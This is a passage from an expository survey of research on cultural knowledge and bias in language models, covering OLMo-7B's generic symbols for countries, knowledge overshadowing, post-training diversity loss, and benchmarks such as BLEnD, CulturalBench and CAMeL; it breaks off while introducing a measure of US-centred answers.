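Li, Goel and colleagues sort the links between symbols and countries into four kinds.

| Association | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The training text links the symbol to this country far more than to others | Miso soup for Japan |
| Diffuse | The model names the symbol for at least 55 of the 110 countries, without a strong link to any | Chicken, jeans |
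| Carried over | The symbol is memorised for one country, but the model names it for another | Kimono for South Korea |
| Weak generalisation | The symbol is a vaguer version of a memorised one, or is built from diffuse ones | Robe, from kimono |

A diffuse symbol is equivalent to a generic statement. The paper describes such symbols as "not informative, not distinctive, not interesting", but not necessarily wrong.

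Carried-over symbols aren't necessarily wrong either. Of the four that the paper examines closely, only the South Korean kimono is a clear mistake. The others are the hijab (memorised for Iran, named for Saudi Arabia), biryani (memorised for India, named for Pakistan) and churrasco (memorised for Brazil, named for Chile). Many Saudi women wear a hijab, biryani is as much a Pakistani dish as an Indian one, and churrasco is a popular sandwich in Chile. MEMOED assigns the hijab to Iran because the training text links it most strongly with Iran, and then counts every hijab named for Saudi Arabia as carried over.

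Li, Goel and colleagues suspected that models associate one country's symbols with another when training documents discuss both countries together. For the hijab, the documents that mention Iran and Saudi Arabia are largely about women, Islam and government. For biryani, the documents are about recipes and restaurants. This explanation seems reasonable for neighbouring countries with much in common, but it works less well for other pairs. The model also described a neighbour from El Salvador as wearing a kimono, and the keywords from documents that mention Japan, El Salvador and kimonos include "martial", "dell" and "laptop".

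To find weak generalisations, the researchers had an instruction-tuned version of OLMo complete a definition by saying, for example, what type of garment a kimono looks like. If the answer contained "robe", they treated "robe" as a generalisation of "kimono". This shows that the words are related, but not that the model produced "robe" by generalising from "kimono", since it could have learned "robe" from pages about bathrobes.

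### Why so few answers contain memorised symbols

Nearly half of the different foods OLMo-7B named were memorised for at least one country, but only about 4% of its answers about food contained a dish memorised for the country in the prompt.

| Association | Share of different foods | Share of food answers | Share of different garments | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 46% | 4.1% | 26% | 0.8% |
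| Diffuse | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Carried over | counted as memorised | 11% | counted as memorised | 4% |
| Weak generalisation | 38% | 5% | 65% | 3% |

(The paper's counts of garments add up to slightly more than their total. The remaining foods are typos, brand names and inventions.)

The first food column counts each food once, however often the model named it, and the second counts answers. There were 33,000 answers about food. If each answer named a single food, the 98 diffuse foods came up about 270 times each, and the 1,098 memorised foods came up little more than once each for their own country.

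The easier rule for rare symbols probably also raises the 46%. If the model named a dish once, for one country, the dish counted as memorised even when only one document in a hundred linked it to that country. A percentage of distinct symbols can therefore make a model look much more specific than it would to someone who asks it one question.

The rates also varied widely between countries. Memorised dishes appeared in 42% of the answers about Mexico, almost 30% of those about India, 11.5% of those about China and none of those about Trinidad and Tobago. Of the 110 countries and regions, 97 had at least one memorised food, and the average was about 11. Only 45 had a memorised garment. The model produced no clothing memorised for Yemen, and about 21% of its answers about Yemen contained garments memorised for other countries.

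Countries that appear in more training documents tend to have more memorised symbols. Kendall's tau was 0.51 for food and 0.42 for clothing, so for food about three quarters of country pairs were in the same order in both rankings. In the earlier neighbour study, which counted every symbol, most of the correlations were negative. The contrast suggests that a country with more text gets more symbols of its own, and that the total symbol count is a poor measure of this effect. But some of the correlation comes from the method itself. A symbol becomes memorised through documents that mention the country, and when the same symbol is linked to several countries, as the hijab is, the one with more documents has an advantage.

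The United States is among the countries with the most text, yet 96% of the answers about American clothing were diffuse. One reason is surely that jeans and T-shirts are typical American clothing, but the model named them for most other countries too, so by definition they did not count as American.

### Overshadowing by frequent words

The paper attributes the chicken and the jeans to overshadowing, an effect described in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). A model can give an answer it has read very often instead of a rarer one that fits the prompt better. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". The model associated the country with its leader so strongly that the word "singer" had too little effect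 on the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial data in which one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as another. They then measured how often the model gave the common answer when the rare one was correct. This error rate R followed

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is how many times more common the dominant pattern is, and α and P₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The rate rose in the same way with the size of the model, up to 13 billion parameters, and with the length of the prompt relative to the part that should decide the answer. In "My neighbor is Yemeni. My neighbor is probably wearing", that part is one word in nine.

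*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how this imbalance arises in pretraining. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little each time a fact appears, so a fact that appears a thousand times as often gets roughly a thousand times as much adjustment. Adjustments for common facts can also overwrite those for rare ones. When a model has learned little about a country, it can still predict the next word fairly well by choosing one that would suit most countries.

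To measure overshadowing in OLMo-7B, Li, Goel and colleagues divided the number of times a diffuse symbol appears in the training text by the number for each memorised symbol, and averaged the results:

r = (1/N) Σ_j count(diffuse symbol) / count(memorised symbol j)

For clothing, r was at least 1,000 for almost every diffuse symbol, but a few very rare garments can produce a figure that high. If "shirt" appears a million times, one memorised garment 100,000 times and another 100 times, the two ratios are 10 and 10,000, and their average is 5,005.

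Diffuse symbols with a higher r came up for more countries, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food. Every diffuse symbol is compared with the same memorised ones, so ranking them by r is the same as ranking them by frequency. This means that more common words came up for more countries. Overshadowing would produce this result, but so would the simpler possibility that people in most countries eat chicken and wear shirts, and writers mention both often. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change the training text, for example by removing most mentions of jeans, and retrain the model.

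Sampling settings could also have favoured common words, because OLMo-7B sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Li, Goel and colleagues tried limits of 20 and 80, and higher and lower temperatures. Each time, the set of symbols overlapped with the original by more than 90%, so the exact settings made little difference. They didn't report a test without a limit.

A bigger uncertainty is how far the results apply to other models. A slightly newer OLMo of the same size gave similar correlations, but all the prompts were in English and neither model had instruction tuning. In the earlier neighbour study, the output of GPT-4, which is instruction-tuned, tended towards distinctive clothes. The work could now be repeated on a larger, instruction-tuned model, because *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training text,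 including the text from its later training.

### Does later training make answers more uniform?

OLMo-7B gave mostly generic answers with no training after pretraining, so later training can't be the only cause, though it could make the problem worse. After instruction tuning, developers often add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind that raters prefer. Many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct or otherwise successful answers.

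*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved after each of these stages. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and software measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A model trained to reason before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety at instruction tuning and almost none afterwards. A model trained for ordinary chat lost 38% at instruction tuning, 23% at preference training and 5% at reinforcement learning. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

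Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the training examples. The reasoning version's examples came from only two other models, while the chat version's came from more varied sources. In creative writing, both versions used more varied wording than the base model, but their stories were more similar to each other, much as GPT-3 used different phrases to describe the same refreshing Vietnamese drinks. Many users may still prefer these stories, since a language model acting as judge chose them over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

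The stage that matters most also varies between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured how many continuations remain plausible as OLMo 2 writes a story.

This 2026 paper reports that in the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced the measure by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced it by 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%.

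Preference training can favour conventional answers because of the people who rate them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters tend to choose the answer a base model would find more likely, even when the answers are equally correct. A rater who has heard of couscous but not of chakhchoukha, an Algerian dish of torn flatbread and stew, might prefer the answer with couscous just because it is familiar. The paper's own experiments show that instruction tuning can make a model's answers either narrower or more varied, depending on the model and the examples.

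Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness is already present after pretraining and that later training brings it out. They asked base models to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start of the prompt, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. The model had no further training between the two tests, and the added words only made the text look like a chatbot's reply.

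They also added one example of an unusual metaphor, in which time is a sandwich, to about a thousand instruction-tuning examples. The tuned model didn't use it, and 48% of its answers still compared time to a river. The sandwich metaphor appeared in answers only when the tuning data included five to seven copies of it. Adding a single example of an already popular metaphor, however, made that metaphor even more common in the answers. If descriptions of countries work the same way, adding one good example about Yemeni clothing may have very little effect. Fortier and colleagues also found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in the training text couldn't by itself predict which answers would dominate, so overshadowing by common words is at best part of the explanation.

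Some of the evidence that models give uniform answers is disputed. Dhingra describes the "Artificial Hivemind", a 2025 finding that answers converge on the same ideas, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed three of the original study's main results. They object that it compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more. Some of the effect remained after a fairer comparison, and they leave open whether the Hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety. Their objection doesn't affect the results for Olmo 3, because Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of a model on the same prompts.

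Few of these experiments concern culture, but *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to respond more like members of particular cultural groups. The responses matched the groups better on average but lost much of the variation between members of the same group. Gemma 2's match score rose by 2.2 points, while its diversity score fell by 17 points to 0.5.

Uniform answers can still be specific, like the ones that named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. None of these studies measured whether later training makes descriptions of countries more generic.

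### Rare knowledge in larger models

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its currency. How consistently a model encoded a relation correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data, and less with how often either appeared alone. This supports MEMOED's focus on documents that contain both the symbol and the country. Models with 6 or 7 billion parameters needed far fewer joint appearances to learn a relation than a model with 1 billion.

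By 2026, the largest models had stored nearly all the facts in one demanding test but couldn't always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer and having it either complete the passage or answer a question added at the end. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately.

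Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read ones. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. Reasoning may therefore help them recall customs described on Wikipedia, but the test didn't cover customs that nobody has written down. A quiz question also requires the model to find one right answer, whereas it can answer a prompt about a neighbour's dinner with "chicken" and not search for anything more specific.

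Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap in 18 open models with up to about 35 billion parameters. They used 27 roles from mythology, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures. When a model processed a sentence containing a god's name, a simple classifier could identify the culture from the model's internal numbers 79% of the time, though the spelling of the names alone gives 60%. The models picked the right name from a list of ten 67% of the time but produced it unaided only 26% of the time. This drop is better evidence than the classifier result that a model can recognise a name and still fail to produce it. Larger models did better, but even the best, Gemma 4 31B, produced the right name only 43% of the time, compared with 95% when picking from the list.

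Overshadowing explains some of these mistakes. When models chose the wrong name for a Roman god from the list, they chose the Greek equivalent about half the time, an error like placing the kimono in South Korea. Overshadowing explains the unaided answers less well. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so models rarely kept giving one famous name in place of the right one.

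Whether newer models draw on more of what they have stored depends on which models one compares. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 models write about 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims:

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

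Here p_i is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims give D = 4, but if one makes up 97% and the others 1% each, D is only 1.2. The measure avoids the problem with OLMo's foods, where hundreds of dishes the model rarely named made up nearly half the list.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621, below the 3,110 for a plain web search. But within a generation, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, so they tend to repeat the same claims. The most common of these were general information about the topic.

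## Quizzes on everyday life written by local people

OLMo-7B named chicken and jeans for most of the world, but these answers don't show whether it had learned anything more specific about each country. Direct questions can help show this. If a model can say what Ethiopians buy from street stalls, its generic descriptions of Ethiopian food come from a failure to use what it has learned, but if it can't, the knowledge may be missing.

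### The same 500 questions in 16 places

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about daily life. At least two people from each place first wrote questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. The researchers told these writers to avoid stereotypes and purely factual questions. The researchers then removed duplicates and questions that made sense for only one country, and put each country's name into the rest, as in "What street food do people from the UK like to eat?"

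Each question went to five people from each place, who answered in their own language. They could give up to three short answers and couldn't use search engines or chatbots. For eight of the places, including Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam in north-eastern India, Myung and colleagues couldn't find enough people through an online recruitment site, so the same five people answered every question.

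Some of the answers could come from a guidebook, such as tacos, which all five Mexicans named as a street food. Others are less predictable. Four of the five Ethiopians named chips as a street food, and three of the Northern Nigerians named sweeping as a popular weekend activity for a family with a child.

The quiz contains 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages and 37,557 multiple-choice questions, all in English. A short answer counts as correct if it contains an answer that any of the five people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the right option is the most common local answer, and the wrong ones are mostly answers that people elsewhere gave to the same question.

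### How answer options raise the score

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did best overall. The table gives its percentage of correct answers for nine of the places.

| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.3 |
| Britain | 82.8 | 82.8 | 94.2 |
| South Korea | 81.0 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
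| China | 77.3 | 70.9 | 93.7 |
| Iran | 73.0 | 65.5 | 86.5 |
| North Korea | 49.3 | 46.6 | 78.6 |
| Assam | 49.1 | 54.1 | 71.8 |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.9 | 37.7 | 76.4 |
| Ethiopia | 25.9 | 46.0 | 66.5 |

The gap in scores between the United States and Ethiopia is 57 points when the questions are in the local languages. Much of that gap is due to Amharic, since GPT-4 scored 20 points higher on Ethiopia in English than in Amharic. For China and South Korea, GPT-4 did better in the local language. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, because the English answers had to match translations of what local people said, and a translator may have picked a different word than GPT-4 did.

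All the scores are higher with answer options. The question about street food in Ethiopia shows why. Its accepted answers are chips and qollo, a snack of roasted grain. GPT-4 answered most questions about Ethiopian food with injera, the country's sour flatbread, which would be wrong here. A multiple-choice version might offer chips, tacos, döner kebab and tteokbokki (Korean rice cakes), the top answers in Ethiopia, Mexico, Azerbaijan and South Korea. A model with no training data on Ethiopian street food can rule out the last three because they belong to other countries, and injera isn't an option.

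Luck also helps. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers Ethiopia's score from 66.5% to 55% and Britain's from 94.2% to 92%. This widens the gap between them from 28 points to 37, which is also the gap in the English short answers, so guessing alone could explain why Ethiopia's gap looks smaller in multiple choice. Guessing alone can't explain the change for Northern Nigeria, whose gap with Britain falls from 45 points in the short answers to 24 in multiple choice even after the correction. The five Northern Nigerians agreed with each other less than people anywhere else did, and the multiple-choice version leaves out questions on which no two people gave the same answer.

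The short-answer scores, on the other hand, are too low. For each place, Myung and colleagues had local people review 120 of GPT-4's answers that the software had marked wrong. With half marks for answers that suit only some people, these answers earned 82.5% for Britain and 28% for Ethiopia. If the same rates hold for all the answers marked wrong, GPT-4's real scores were about 97% for Britain and 47% for Ethiopia in Amharic, which still leaves a gap of about 50 points.

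These checks also show what GPT-4 wrote when it didn't have the right answer. For Ethiopia, 48% of the checked answers were stereotyped, compared with less than 1% for Britain and the United States. GPT-4 suggested couscous for an Algerian picnic and feta as the favourite flavour of crisps in Greece. It gave nasi goreng, which is fried rice, as Indonesia's most popular food made from wheat. When OLMo-7B lacked the right answer it gave chicken, while GPT-4 gave the country's most famous dish. The same gap in knowledge can therefore produce a generic statement or a stereotype, perhaps depending on how strongly the prompt asks for something national.

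### Four true-or-false questions in place of one

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let contributors choose their own subjects. Each contributor described something from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned this into a question with four options, which the contributor could revise to make it harder for another AI model. Five people from the country or region then checked each question. The benchmark contains the 1,696 questions on which at least four of the five agreed, covering 45 countries and regions.

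In the easy format, the model picks one option. In the hard format, it sees each option, such as "tissue" or "book", separately and judges it true or false. It gets credit only if all four judgments are right. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 89.6% in the easy format and 61.4% in the hard one.

A program can beat chance on the easy format without reading the questions. Chiu and colleagues wrote one that picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It got 40.4% right, compared with the 25% expected from chance.

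But the drop to 61.4% also exaggerates how little o1 knew, because making four judgments gives a model four chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, o1 would need to get about 88.5% of single judgments right to score 61.4% (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61), which is close to its score in the easy format.

The hard format reveals more on the 142 questions with several right answers. For example, most people asked which utensils Chinese people usually use would think of chopsticks first, but spoons are also a right answer. Models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on those with several, while the difference for people was only 6 points. Models tended to settle on one answer and reject the others, much as GPT-4 kept returning to injera.

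### Well-served countries outside the West

Scores vary widely among non-Western countries, and some match those for the United States. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 multiple-choice fill-in-the-blank questions about five countries, such as which side of a car the driver sits on. In English, it got 85% right for China, 81% for India and the United States, 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. (A national score can hide regional differences, as BLEnD's much lower score for Assam suggests.) In *CulturalBench*'s hard format, seven models from different companies averaged 57.9% on North America and 51.5% on South Asia, but 41.5% on Eastern Europe and 37.8% on the Middle East. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do well on South Asia partly because AI companies hire many people in India to write and rate training examples.

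BLEnD reports a much higher score for Iran, 65% in English, even without answer options. The two quizzes cover different things, so a low score may reflect the questions as much as the model's knowledge of the country.

Shen and colleagues also blanked out the country in statements from CANDLE and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. It identified Kenya 45% of the time in English and 61% in Swahili, though the Swahili wording is itself a clue. In another test, they gave models statements that are true everywhere, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", and asked in which of five countries each was most likely to be true. In English, GPT-4 chose the United States 59% of the time and Iran 1%. The question forces an arbitrary choice, but an unbiased model would have spread its choices more evenly.

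### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairs and invited other teams to compete on it. They tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as a baseline. The table shows some of its scores on the new places, in percent.

| Country | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67.4 | 97.4 |
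| Ecuador | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Ireland | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Bulgaria | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Japan | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Morocco | 43.4 | 84.9 |

Multiple choice now hides most of the differences between countries. Bulgaria scores higher than France in that format but 10 points lower in short answers. Scores of 99% also leave a better model only one point to gain.

In English short answers, GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 43.4% for Morocco to 85.2% for Singapore, a spread of 42 points, compared with 45 points for GPT-4 on the original places. Because the places differ, the two spreads don't establish a trend, but there is no sign that the gap has closed. The best system in the short-answer competition, which used GPT-5.2 and looked up relevant documents before answering, averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1. In English, it did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on Morocco (47.8%) and worse on France (64.0%), which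 narrowed the gap between those two countries from 24 points to 16.

Strict scoring may be lowering these averages. The software requires an exact match, apart from things like word endings and accents. When one team had people check the system's Persian answers, they scored it 18 points higher than the software had.

Some newer systems seem to have closed the gap on the original 16 places. They got near-perfect scores for Ethiopia in Amharic, where GPT-4 scored 26%, and two got perfect scores for China. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained Gemini and GPT-5 on BLEnD, which has been public since 2024. The low agreement among local people supports this suspicion. In China, the most common answer got an average of only three votes out of five, so even a lifelong resident would be unlikely to match the list on every question.

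Other recent tests do show progress, though they don't break it down by country. On *PUMA* (2026), a set of questions about Polish images and documents, the average score rose from 53.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 81.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) uses riddles from many communities. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 79.4% of them, GPT-5.5 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 66.0%, while most other models solved less than 40%. Even the strongest models struggled with riddles from some communities. One riddle from Kenya asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. Several models answered with the railway itself, the thing most closely associated with the riddle's words.

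### Whose answer counts as correct

Five people can't represent a country. In BLEnD, the five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and the five people from Assam were all women. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea, so some of their answers may describe the country as it was years ago.

The two quizzes treat disagreement among respondents in opposite ways. BLEnD's short-answer format accepts every answer that respondents gave, so a model gets the same credit for an answer given by one American as for an answer given by four. This favours places where people's answers varied more. The average question has 4.4 accepted answers for the United States but 2.6 for Ethiopia. But this can't explain most of the gap in scores, because South Korea has a high score with only 2.8 accepted answers, while Assam has a low score with 4.7.

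*CulturalBench* drops questions on which people disagree, which makes the answers more reliable but removes customs that only part of a country follows. Chiu and colleagues made exceptions for the United States and Britain. For example, they sent a question about Wales to people who live there when other Britons didn't know the answer. Dropping disputed questions also raises the human score, which is 92.4%. If the score comes from the same five people whose answers were used to filter the questions, it can't be below 80%, because at least four of them had to agree on every question that was kept.

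BLEnD uses the same questions everywhere, which makes its scores easier to compare but means it can't cover customs that exist in only one country. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that it even includes a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate the holiday. They also object that questions about what people "usually" do invite clichés. This is a fair objection to a question about how people celebrate New Year's Day in Greece, but the Ethiopian chips example shows that local people don't always answer with a cliché.

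In *CulturalBench*, contributors could write about whatever they thought important. Food made up 39% of the Italian questions, and religion 24% of the Israeli ones. These shares give some indication of what people there consider their culture, but they also mean that a model's scores for Italy and Israel are based on rather different sets of questions.

### What a model brings up unasked

The scores for Bulgaria and Ecuador suggest that GPT-4.1 had learned more about daily life there than its short answers show, although elimination and strict scoring account for an unknown part of the difference. The scores for Ethiopia and Morocco are lower in both formats, so missing knowledge is a more likely explanation. The results for Bulgaria and Ecuador fit the finding by Calderon and colleagues that newer models have stored many facts they can't always recall. But the quiz scores are weaker evidence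 than that study, which checked separately whether each fact was stored.

Even a short-answer question gives a model a lot of help, because its writer has already chosen the topic, such as street food, and named the country. Branco and colleagues call the country's name a "linguistic crutch", since people talking to a chatbot don't normally add "in Spain" to their questions. Without the name, though, many of these questions have no single right answer, so removing it tests which country a model assumes as well as what it knows.

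A quiz can't measure whether a model will mention snacks such as chips and qollo when a user asks for a page about Ethiopia. A model with a perfect score could still write about generalities such as colourful festivals and the importance of family. To tell whether a model lacks knowledge or doesn't use it, researchers would have to collect its free descriptions of a country and then quiz it on the specific customs it left out.

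*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) measured how often Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o included items from each of 29 countries in their answers when the user named no country. The prompts were open requests, such as "I want to know more about different cuisines' dishes". Both models represented the countries very unequally.

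## Which country or region a model assumes

When a question doesn't name a country, a model has to infer one from the language and other hints, ask the user, or assume one. Researchers have tested what models assume using Arabic sentences about Arab life, questions whose answers differ between countries, and customs that differ between regions of India.

### Western dishes in Arab sentences

In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), Naous, Ryan and colleagues gave language models Arabic sentences with a gap to fill. They had noticed that models suggested alcohol even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer, although going for a drink in the Arab world often means coffee or tea.

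Their test set, CAMeL, has 628 sentences adapted from posts on Twitter (now X), each with a gap to fill. In 250 of them, only something Arab fits. One begins, in translation, "What the world spoils my Arab cooking skills will fix", and the gap is the dish the writer made. The other 378 are neutral, so something from any culture would fit. CAMeL also has 20,368 items to fill the gaps, such as first names, dishes, drinks, clothes and cities. The researchers sorted these into Arab and Western (European or North American) with the help of two native Arabic speakers.

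They then compared the probabilities a model gives to Arab and Western items in the same gap. For N Arab items a and M Western items b, the Cultural Bias Score is

CBS = (1 / (N × M)) Σ_i Σ_j [P(b_j) > P(a_i)]

The bracket is 1 if the Western item is more likely than the Arab one and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of pairings in which the Western item is more likely. The score should be close to 0% for the Arab sentences, and choosing at random would give 50%.

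Naous and colleagues scored 22 model versions, all from 2024 or earlier and since replaced by newer ones. Average scores on the Arab sentences ranged from 46% to 63%, with GPT-3.5 among the highest.

| Type of item | GPT-3.5, Arab sentences (%) | GPT-3.5, neutral sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 68.7 | 63.4 |
| Men's names | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Food | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Drinks | 66.2 | 67.1 |
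| Authors | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Average of all types | 62.5 | 60.9 |

Naous and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western items. This fits GPT-3.5, but eight of the 22 versions scored below 50%, meaning they slightly favoured Arab items. The more general failure is that giving a sentence an Arab setting hardly changed the models' preferences. GPT-3.5 was about as likely to favour a Western dish in a sentence about Arab cooking as in one about any meal. XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020, was more extreme. In sentences that called for a mosque, its larger version rated a church as more likely in 84% of pairings, compared with 88% in neutral sentences.

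The score also can't show what a model would write. Suppose a model gives kabsa, a Saudi rice dish, a probability of 5%, pizza 3%, lasagna 2%, and makloube, a Levantine dish of rice and vegetables, 1%. Pizza and lasagna are each less likely than kabsa but more likely than makloube, so the score is 50%, even though the most likely dish is Arab. A famous Western dish can be more likely than many obscure Arab ones without ever being the model's top choice. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to score GPT-4, so the only evidence for that model is examples of its completions, some of which contain Western food and names.

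The clothing scores have a separate problem because the annotators counted only traditional dress as Arab, and counted a hoodie as Western. This makes sense for the Arab sentences, which specify "an Arab" garment. But in the neutral sentences, a high score might just mean that the model predicts ordinary clothes.

Naous and colleagues also asked models for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The stories about Arab characters used "poor" more often and tended to begin with the character being born into a poor and modest family, while "wealthy" was more common for men with Western names. As with the Algerian neighbour, the models treated a group as traditional when the prompt gave no reason to, this time based only on a first name.

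### Why Arabic itself causes trouble

One possible cause is the Arabic text that models learn from. Naous and colleagues built a simple model from each of six collections of Arabic text by counting four-word sequences. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those built from international news and web pages. Those built from local news and tweets had the least Western scores. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, so a developer who relies on it for its quality may be adding to the bias.

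Another possible cause was text translated from English. Arabic speakers usually leave out "I" because the verb already shows who is speaking, but translated sentences often keep it. When Naous and colleagues removed the pronoun from the neutral sentences, the score fell for eight of ten multilingual models, but only BLOOM's fell by more than 1.4 points. Even if translated text affects the score, the pronoun explains little of that effect.

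Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that the Arabic language itself is one cause of these biases. They expanded the collection to 58,086 items in Arabic and English, and had models pick out the dish, person or place mentioned in a short text. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, picked correctly.

| Type of item | In Arabic: Arab items (%) | In Arabic: Western items (%) | In English: Arab items (%) | In English: Western items (%) |
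|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The large gaps for places and women's names nearly vanish in English. Naous and Xu's explanation is that many Arabic names are also everyday words. The name of the dish "makloube", for example, also means "flipped", while "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no second meaning. On places whose names are also ordinary words, even the largest models got only about 70% right, compared with nearly 90% on other common Arab places. Some names also match words in other languages that use the Arabic script. The Moroccan town of Ouezzane, for instance, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

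Models are usually thought to fail on things they have seldom read about, and they did fail on names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large web collection. But they also failed on names that appeared more than a million times, because most of those appearances had nothing to do with the place or person. They did best on names between these extremes. The way models divide text adds to the problem. A frequent word tends to become a single token, so a dish and an adjective with the same spelling look identical to the model, and models performed worst on such words.

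In a repeat of the gap-filling test, models also adapted better to Arab settings in English than in Arabic, except for food and drink, where they adapted poorly in both languages. Double meanings can't be the main reason for the poor results on food and drink, since a dish name like "makloube" has only one meaning in English. Double meanings explain a good part of the apparent preference for Western places and people, but much less of the preference for Western food and drink.

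*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models (Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3) in nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Urdu and Hindi. In sentences where only a local item fits, the models still rated the Western one as more likely in 30% to 40% of pairings in most cases. This is below the 50% expected by chance and lower than most of the scores for Arabic, though comparisons across languages are weak evidence. The scores were only slightly higher in neutral sentences, so these models also made little use of the cultural setting. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

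### Questions that leave out the country

The Arab sentences in CAMeL make clear which culture is meant. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions that don't specify a country. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, the national emergency number and when the constitution was signed. To create the test set, LocQA, annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 language-country pairs. The models received only the question.

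The language of a question is sometimes a strong hint about which country is meant. A question in Japanese is almost certainly about Japan, but French is an official language in 29 countries, and a question in French could come from any of them.

To measure the pull towards the United States, Mor-Lan and colleagues use the questions in the 11 languages other than English:

B_US = share of responses that include the US answer − share expected from coincidence

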